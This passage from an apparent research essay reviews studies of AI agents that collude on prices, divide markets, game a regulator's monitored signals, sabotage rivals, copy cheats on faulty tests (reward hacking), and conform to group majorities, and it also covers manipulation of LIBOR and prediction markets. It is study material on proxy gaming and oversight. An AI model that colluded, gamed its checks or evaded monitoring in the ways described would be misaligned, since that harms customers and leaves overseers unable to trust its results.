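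The evidence is divided on whether mixing models reduces collusion. Tran and Yu cite work by Keppo and colleagues that found less collusion between different language models. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found no such effect. They had two agents produce several goods and scored how far the agents divided the market between them, from 1 for competitive behaviour to 4 for severe collusion. Pairs running the same model averaged 3.0, and pairs mixing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI averaged 3.2. As with judges' errors, using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different behaviour.

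A participant with a simple strategy may disrupt a cartel more than one with a different model. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, analysed a market in which the lowest-priced seller makes every sale. Prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1. Sophisticated agents keep prices high with threats, and then one seller lets a human set its prices. The human follows a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have.

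If that seller's profit was no higher than the median, the average market price among N sellers falls to at most

(ln N + 1) / N

The limit is 0.33 with 10 sellers and 0.056 with 100. It falls because a typical seller in a large cartel gets only a small share of the profit. If prices stayed high after that seller switched to a simple strategy, it would capture a substantial part of the market and earn more than its cartel share, so it would have no reason to stay.

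With two sellers the limit is 0.85, which is very weak. If M sellers switch, the price falls further, to at most M / e^(M − 1), or 0.41 for three, regardless of which sellers they are. These figures describe long-run averages in a simplified market where customers care only about price.

However, prices can stay high regardless of the number of sellers if the remaining agents know which sellers have switched and adapt to them. Capable agents could probably learn to recognise a human-run competitor from its prices. Laboratory experiments cited by Collina and colleagues had mixed results. In some, prices rose as more sellers adopted AI, but in another, prices were lower when humans and AI competed than when humans competed alone.

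### Fines, informers and hidden prices

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared two remedies for collusion in their market for several goods. In one version, each agent's prompt included a ban on collusion. In the other, a program monitored the market and enforced public rules. It first issued warnings, then fined repeat violators 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended them. Agents could earn credits against fines by competing again. The researchers ran each version 90 times.

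| Measure | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (1 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the ban was in place. Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, but only with steady enforcement. The program imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

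The size of the effect may be misleading, because the program detected collusion mainly from market concentration and firm specialisation, the same two measures used to calculate the collusion score. The agents also received a notice every round listing what the program monitored. They could therefore have learned to avoid the monitored pattern while holding back output in some other way, which would be proxy gaming against the regulator. Profits fell by 16%, as they should if competition increased, but the fines account for part of that fall. A fairer test would measure what customers paid, using a figure not used in enforcement.

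Penalties have also reduced collusion among Q-learning programs. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which a program lost reward whenever its price exceeded the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. Programs that all charge the same high price avoid this penalty, so it presumably works by discouraging any program from raising its price first.

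Human cartels often break up because a member informs on the others. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, a member that had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar reward for the first AI agent to report a scheme and hand over its records. Sol and Opus 5 were willing to betray their partners, which suggests that some agents would take the offer. The reward would also give agents a reason to report schemes they had made up, so someone would have to verify the records.

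Market designers can also make cheating on a cartel easier to hide. In a sealed-bid auction, a member can undercut the agreed price and win before the others find out. But this secrecy conflicts with the transparency that helps buyers compare sellers. One compromise is to show each buyer the offers made to it, give regulators the full record, and hide agents' current prices from their rivals.

New competitors also help reduce collusion. France's three mobile operators avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. They then launched low-cost brands. Few companies can afford to enter the market for frontier AI models, but many can sell services built on existing models.

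Penalties are harder to apply to an AI agent than to a company. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could change a punished model slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record. Fining the company that deploys the agent avoids this problem, but it may punish the company for behaviour it didn't request and couldn't have predicted. Strict penalties may also deter agents from useful cooperation, such as sharing warnings about a faulty part.

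*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* recommends testing agents before firms may use them to make market decisions. It recommends judging them by what they do in realistic simulations because their written reasoning is unreliable. Such a test could include Tran and Yu's forced price cuts. Examiners would have to assess an agent's prices as well as its reaction to a cut, because an agent can react harmlessly and still habitually set harmful prices. They would also need to vary the rivals, since the same small model learned to ignore its competitors, treat them as threats or match them, depending on which ones it trained against.

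## Whether groups of agents behave better than one agent

Agents can affect one another's behaviour without colluding. A team has more chances than a single agent to notice a problem, but each member may leave it to someone else. Researchers have tested this by giving the same job to one AI agent and to a group of agents running the same model. Most of these experiments measure ethical conduct or coordination, and only a few measure proxy gaming.

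### Teams that met business goals at the expense of ethics

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, set 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each request on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In the other two tasks, an AI software team built a program, one to recommend news articles and the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

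One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on scales from 0 to 1, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers because it judged this to be predatory lending, and it proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

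The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

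An AI judge scored the consultancy proposals against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap.

The gap depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was as large as Opus 4.1's, while Opus 4.5 had almost none except in the news task. The two OpenAI models mostly had no gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the format that the teams used. The team's structure mattered much less. Across 90 randomly chosen consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the main influence on ethics was how many members had instructions to ignore it.

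These scores measure ethical conduct, not proxy gaming, since a proposal that exploits borrowers may well produce the profit the client asked for. The news task comes closer to measuring proxy gaming, because page views are a proxy for the value readers get from a news site, and the teams raised views by recommending more misinformation.

The transcripts suggest why the teams did worse. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only searched the web or projected revenue did not. Some of these narrower agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while most teams built no explicit safeguards. Drexler expected narrow tasks to keep services safe because a narrow service has no wider goal to pursue.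 But a narrow service also has no reason to protect anything its instructions leave out.

### When every agent leaves safety to another

Members of a group may each do less about a problem because others could deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in the same two software tasks, comparing one agent with a team of eight programmers and a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts.

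In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, but the program could treat only 14 within the cost limit. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss. In the news task, safety was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table gives the difference between teams and single agents in percentage points.

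| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So tests of single agents aren't enough for a developer to predict how a team will behave, and neither are tests of the same team on a different task.

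Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, saw it miss patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some agents noticed the missed patients but said another agent should fix the problem, and others did nothing. With results from the five models pooled, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours statistically explain 84% of it. In the news task they explain only 16%, partly because teams there rarely noticed any harm. The researchers didn't control these behaviours, so neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the gap.

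The obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that safety was their responsibility didn't consistently help either. A group chat helped some models but not others.

Teams did best when the project manager both wrote a document describing what the whole system had to do to be safe and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. With both measures, Mythos Preview's teams caught 84 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams, while a single agent caught 60 points more than ordinary teams. In the news task, the combination brought every model's teams, except Opus 4.6's, within a few points of a single agent of the same model.

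A program can catch every case by treating everyone, so catching more cases than the single agent doesn't necessarily show better judgement. The remedy also partly reverses the division of labour, because it again makes one agent responsible for the whole. This fits Ngo's argument that somebody has to oversee bounded services and that the overseer can't be narrow.

### One agent for each user

In both of these studies, team members shared a goal, but agents that serve different customers may not. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent, called a coordinator, serve all the users. It tests up to five models in 77 scenarios. The main scores measure coordination, meaning how much the group achieved with something its members had to share.

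In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that language models process, but had only 100 million. The users' messages implied which jobs mattered most, but the agents didn't know the values used for scoring. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% and the coordinator 32%.

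Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. Giving all the agents clear instructions worked in two other settings. In one, four users wanted their code fixes accepted before a release deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the possible value and the coordinator 92%, but teams that knew the release manager's priorities reached about 97%.

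In the other, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time and the coordinator 84.3%. The agents often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid moving anyone. When told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the teams succeeded 95.3% of the time. These comparisons favor the teams somewhat, because the coordinators worked without the extra instructions. They still show that much of the teams' shortfall came from unclear priorities, and that separate agents can do well when given clear ones.

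More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time when agents could share patient notes but not message one another, and 69.5% of the time when they could also send messages.

The last setting involved group meals and trips where one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. In nearly every team, someone messaged the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message reached it. Putting one agent in charge of ordering barely helped. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

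A different failure occurs when agents rely on what most of the group already believes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that discussed a choice, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent given all the facts was almost always right. This is also a failure of coordination, but it matters for catching proxy gaming because an inspector with the only evidence of a cheat still has to persuade the others.

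### How one accepted cheat spreads

The most direct test of proxy gaming in groups is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

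When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions rather than from teamwork. The sentence told agents what the proxy was, by saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given the same sentence, and that only 4 of 68 agents in teams did once it was removed from their instructions.

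Teammates had more influence once one of them had cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

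But an agent can pick up a cheat from its own work almost as easily as from a teammate's. When Vaid labelled the accepted code as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was labelled as a teammate's. A unified optimizer that works through a long series of problems could therefore learn from its own successful cheats.

An accepted cheat seems to have less influence on later problems when agents are short-lived. After seeing one, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. This is some of the best evidence for bounding agents, and it suggests that designers should limit what agents pass to their successors as well as how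 long each one works.

Some agents copied cheats that had already been caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Rivals who expose gaming may therefore need to do so before others see it succeed.

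Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

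Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, took small open models that had learned to cheat during training and showed their code to other agents as examples from different tasks. They counted new code as cheating only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check. After ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. OpenAI's model did best here and Anthropic's did best in Vaid's tests, so no developer's models are reliably immune.

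Hu and colleagues then passed each agent's successful code to the next agent. Across all the tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating sometimes continued after the agent that first cheated had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the agents wrote more persuasive justifications for it.

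The same experiments showed that selection can favour cheating. Agents that assigned the work sometimes preferred coders that cheated, even though the assigning agents did not cheat. Cheating solutions also got through when the system chose among several candidates. Code review reduced the number of cheating solutions delivered, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine ones.

### Conformity and the size of the group

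Agents may copy a cheat because it shows them a method that works, but they also tend to follow a majority when there is nothing to learn from it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 agents running the same model in a group and gave them a choice between two opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described almost all the results:

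probability of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight leaning towards A. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time, so the group stays with B. If h were 0.5, an agent would still choose A about 17% of the time against the same majority, which is enough to move the group to A. When β is 2, a group can get stuck on B despite its leaning towards A only if h is below about 0.27.

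A group could settle on the opinion its agents leaned against for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Groups that started evenly divided usually settled on the opinion their agents leaned towards, so in most cases something had to move them to the other one. A few stubborn agents could sometimes do this. For some pairs, it took a number of stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group, and the group kept its new opinion after they left.

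The size of the group also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five rounds. GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between one pair of words, but groups of GPT-4o agents tended to agree on the same one. The chance that a group agreed on that word was 60% with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and virtually 100% with 1,000.

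Groups amplified a single agent's preference in some cases and reversed it in others. For one pair of words, groups of six or more Llama agents settled on the word a single agent was less likely to choose. Adding agents therefore doesn't simply average out their preferences, and a test with three agents may reveal little about a system with a thousand.

Neither experiment measures gaming or ethical conduct. "Misaligned" here means only that a group departs from its members' own leanings, and some of the choices De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents were as harmless as tea or coffee. The agents gave brief answers without working on a task, and all the agents in a group ran the same model. But a similar pull towards the majority could help cheating persist once it is common. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time after seeing one accepted cheat and 68% after seeing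 three.

Copies of a model can also behave alike without influencing one another, for the same reason that similar judges share errors. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a joint programming project, 18 gave their first branch of the code the same name. If a proxy has an obvious weakness, many copies may find it independently.

### Rivals and a single optimizer

In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents pooled their efforts to cheat on a shared test. The incident is strong evidence that separating agents protects against gaming only while the separation holds, but much weaker evidence about the effects of competition. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents ran on a few closely related models and faced the same kind of automatic scorer, so a trick that helped one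 could help the others. Agents competing for a single contract would lose by sharing such a trick.

It's also unclear how much the group changed its members. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to discover the others unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those who did may have needed little persuading.

Competing agents can misbehave in ways that a single agent can't. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning that the others existed. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage one another's work, though 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A single agent would have had nobody to sabotage, but giving all three agents consistent instructions would also have avoided the conflict. The experiment measured how agents act when their instructions conflict, not whether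 competing agents game a proxy.

None of the experiments above compares competing agents with a single optimizer that has the same total amount of search, using a measure of the target that neither side can influence. Most compare one agent with several cooperating ones. Others put agents in conflict but measure coordination or sabotage. *The Hunger Game Debate* compared models with and without rivalry, but every version had several models.

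A fair comparison gives a team and a single agent the same total number of attempts, because a team otherwise usually makes more. If one candidate in 1,000 hits the grader bug, an agent that tries 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding it, and ten such agents have about a 63% chance between them. The team will appear far more prone to gaming, although a single agent with 1,000 attempts would have the same chance of finding the bug.

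Some researchers have controlled for the amount of computing, but only in studies of performance. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a team and a single agent the same total number of model calls. The team scored 0.015 higher, well within the noise. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only tied. Anthropic found that 45 cooperating agents and a set of independent agents searching the same code found software flaws at a similar cost per flaw. If dividing the work doesn't improve performance for the same resources, the case for it depends more on safety, which neither comparison measured.

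A better experiment could compare four setups, each with 1,000 attempts at a programming task: one agent, ten isolated agents with 100 attempts each, ten agents that cooperate, and ten that compete for a single prize. All the agents would run the same model and know the same visible tests, and the buyer would use those tests to choose the final program. Hidden checks would show whether that program worked. Comparing the isolated agents with the competing ones would show the effect of competition, and repeating the experiment with models from different developers would show whether diversity helps. Vaid's faulty tests and Hu and colleagues' stricter check already provide most of what this experiment would need.

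One obstacle to comparing arrangements is the number of tokens required. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens, and comparing rare cheats would take many runs of each arrangement.

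## Whether market prices withstand manipulation

A market divides measurement among traders who each risk money on an opinion. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a drug passes its trial. Someone who wants the drug to look promising can push up the contract's price, but only by overpaying traders who expect to profit from the mistake. A surgeon, by contrast, can raise a survival rate by turning away sicker patients without spending any money.

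The idea that prices can combine what many people know comes mostly from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use "knowledge initially dispersed among all the people". In his example, when a source of tin fails, the price rises and users everywhere save tin, although most never learn what happened. No central planner has to gather the facts. However, the buyers in this example want tin, and none of them trades to mislead people who read the price.

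### The cost of moving a price

Suppose the drug's real chance of passing is 50% and the best-informed traders know it. A manipulator buys 20,000 contracts, pushing the price up steadily from 50 to 70 cents, so the average contract costs 60 cents. Each is worth 50 cents on average, so the manipulator expects to lose $2,000 and the sellers expect to gain it.

Keeping the price at 0.70 costs more. Anyone can now sell a contract worth 50 cents for 70 cents. If other traders sell another 100,000 contracts, the manipulator must buy them all to keep the price from falling, and expects to lose a further $20,000 to the sellers.

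Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that this subsidy can make prices more accurate than they would be without a manipulator. In their model, some traders know more than others about a contract's value. The manipulator wants to make money but also wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. Those traders allow for any push they expect, so only the unexpected part affects the price. Like any other trading unrelated to the drug's prospects, that part gives informed traders more to win, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed.

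A basic version of this kind of model shows how large the effect can be. If N traders know the contract's value, the price removes a share N / (N + 1) of the uncertainty about it, measured as variance, and each of them earns

A / ((N + 1) × √N)

where A is proportional to the typical size of uninformed trading. Suppose A is $1,000 and it costs $190 to research the drug. Two informed traders earn $236 each, but three would earn only $144 each, so two do the research and the price removes two thirds of the uncertainty. If an unpredictable manipulator doubles the amount of uninformed trading, four traders can earn $200 each. The price then removes four fifths of the uncertainty.

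Hanson called prediction market prices "especially incorruptible" in *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias. But the model assumes that other traders know roughly how much manipulation to expect. If they don't suspect any, they may mistake a manipulator's push on the price for news about the drug.

### Experiments on manipulated markets

In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory market, where some traders received an extra payment that depended on the median price. These traders made higher offers, but the others anticipated this and adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and prices remained as accurate as before. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea and Porter added observers who had to forecast values from the prices alone. Some traders tried to mislead them, but the observers' forecasts didn't get detectably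 worse.

Other laboratory results are less reassuring. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could make prices uninformative and mislead the people who relied on them. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that the mere suspicion of manipulation led managers to ignore useful prices and choose worse policies, so a manipulator can do harm without moving the price.

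In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report the largest field experiment, which used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on politics, AI, sport and other topics. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. They then tracked the gap between the average price in the markets they had pushed up and the average in those they had pushed down.

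| Time since the bets | Gap in percentage points | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Traders corrected the prices slowly and only in part. After a week, they had undone 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in markets with fewer. They had undone 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus offered a separate estimate for the same question and 23% where it didn't. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

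These markets had only 27 traders on average, and the bets were tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play currency (worth $2 in donations to charity) to move. Someone who reversed a $2 push from 0.50 to 0.55 could have expected to gain about ten cents. Many traders didn't bother, but that is weak evidence of what they would do for thousands of dollars.

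A follow-up on 110 Manifold markets used a currency that people could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and traders again undid only part of the change within six days. Larger markets offer bigger rewards for correcting prices, but Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that price changes of the same size might last longer there, because reversing them takes more money and traders are more likely to think an expensive bet reflects inside knowledge.

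### What traders need to correct a price

In Rasooly and Rozzi's theoretical model, traders can leave a manipulated price only partly corrected. In one simulation, 11 traders held probability estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and an outsider pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.55. The traders undid only about 40% of the push, even with plenty of time. All had reason to sell, but each disliked risk and sold only a little more.

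Correction is weaker still when traders learn from the price. In the model, a trader who started with belief π and sees a price p moves to

new belief = λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ is the weight the trader gives to the price. Someone who believed the drug had a 50% chance, sees a price of 0.70 and gives it half the weight now believes 60%. The expected gain from selling at 0.70 falls from 20 cents to 10. If λ is 1 for everybody, the push never fades.

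Traders also need capital. Selling a contract at 70 cents means setting aside 30 cents to cover a possible loss, so selling 100,000 contracts ties up $30,000 until the trial ends. If the drug really has a 50% chance, the sellers lose all of it half the time. The bet is very profitable on average, but a trader with only $30,000 in savings would be unwise to make it.

The manipulator's profits outside the market matter just as much. In the drug example, holding the price at 0.70 costs $22,000, which is a small expense if the high price persuades investors to put $10 million into the company. The manipulator also has to hold the price only until the investors decide, which may be long before the trial ends. A price is therefore safest as a guide when the money available to correct it is large compared with what the decision is worth.

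### How banks gamed LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. At least $300 trillion of loans and other contracts depended on it. Each day, every bank on a panel submitted an estimate of its own borrowing rate. For much of the 2000s the dollar panel had 16 banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight.

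This trimmed average limited what one bank could do. Suppose the banks submit 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.16%, giving a rate of 5.085%. Some of the banks with the highest submissions then switch to 4%.

| Banks that switch | New rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.075% | −0.010 |
| 4 | 5.045% | −0.040 |
| 5 | 4.910% | −0.175 |

A single bank can lower the rate by only 0.01 points, however low its submission, whereas it would lower a plain average by about 0.07. If five banks submit absurdly low figures, one of those figures survives the trimming and counts toward the rate, so the trimming starts to offer less protection.

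A change of 0.01 percentage points could gain $250,000 for a trader whose contracts depended on three months' interest on $10 billion. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which fined Barclays £59.5 million in 2012, found that the bank's traders had asked colleagues for helpful dollar submissions at least 173 times between 2005 and 2009. Later that year it fined UBS £160 million after documenting at least 2,000 improper requests. UBS traders had also approached other banks and rewarded brokers who tried to influence other banks' submissions, so a trader could get around the limit on a single bank's influence.

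Banks also had a reason to err in the same direction without colluding. During the financial crisis, a high submission suggested that a bank was in trouble, and the regulator found that Barclays had lowered its figures to avoid that impression. If most of the panel does this, trimming the extremes still leaves an average that is too low, just as averaging the scores of correlated judges keeps their shared error.

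Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on traders being able to profit by correcting a false price. LIBOR divided the measurement among many banks, but nobody could profit by correcting a false submission, because a submission was an opinion, not an offer to trade. For the same reason, a false submission cost the bank nothing. False submissions were also hard to prove. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't shown that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted. The main replacement for dollar LIBOR uses the interest rates on actual overnight loans, so anyone who wants to distort it has to make real transactions.

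### Changing what a contract pays on

Trading can correct a false price only if the contract eventually pays according to the truth. If a manipulator changes the event, or the record that decides the payment, the distorted price turns out to be right and the people who bet against it lose, no matter how many of them there are or how much capital they have.

The simplest recent example is suspected tampering with a thermometer. Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction-market exchanges, settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport, according to Euronews (2026). On 6 April the reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes, while other sources showed no such rise, and one user made almost €30,000. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a second jump, on 15 April, when a trader made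 a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet, which implies that each $1 contract cost about half a cent.

The French weather service inspected the station and filed a police complaint about tampering. Online rumours blamed a hairdryer or a lighter, but investigators had not established a method when NPR reported the case. The market price had been sensible, since the temperature in Paris probably never reached the winning level. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that other traders helped to spot the anomaly. Their discovery didn't change what the contract paid.

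Other bettors pressured a journalist. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in open ground near Beit Shemesh. The report affected a Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes death threats from bettors who wanted him to change the article. According to CTech, Polymarket blocked the accounts and promised to give the users' details to the authorities.

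Manipulators can also trade in one market to win a bet in another. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price just above the starting price. The contract then pays out, and the trader accepts the loss on the Bitcoin as a cost of winning the bet.

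After the contract's launch in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when pushing the price is most likely to decide the outcome. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds. If the trades had reflected news about Bitcoin, the price change should have lasted.

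Dai and colleagues then looked at roughly 1,600 windows with unusually heavy late trading. When that trading went against a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in the suspect windows but only broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

Bitcoin has many informed traders with capital, but they did not correct the price until a few seconds after the bet had settled.

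### How exchanges and regulators responded

Polymarket changed the Bitcoin contract in August, a few weeks after the study became public. It now settles on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push that lasts ten seconds has a sixth of the effect. The surge in late trading largely disappeared. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspect accounts made $7.4 million in suspect windows, but in the 79 days after, they made $8,000.

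The fall in profits somewhat overstates the success. Dai and colleagues picked those accounts because they had made money in the earlier period, and any group of past winners includes some who were lucky and will do worse later. The change in Bitcoin trading is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which accounts had made money. A longer window may also be enough to deter manipulation. Polymarket's 15-minute contract had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but late trading rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

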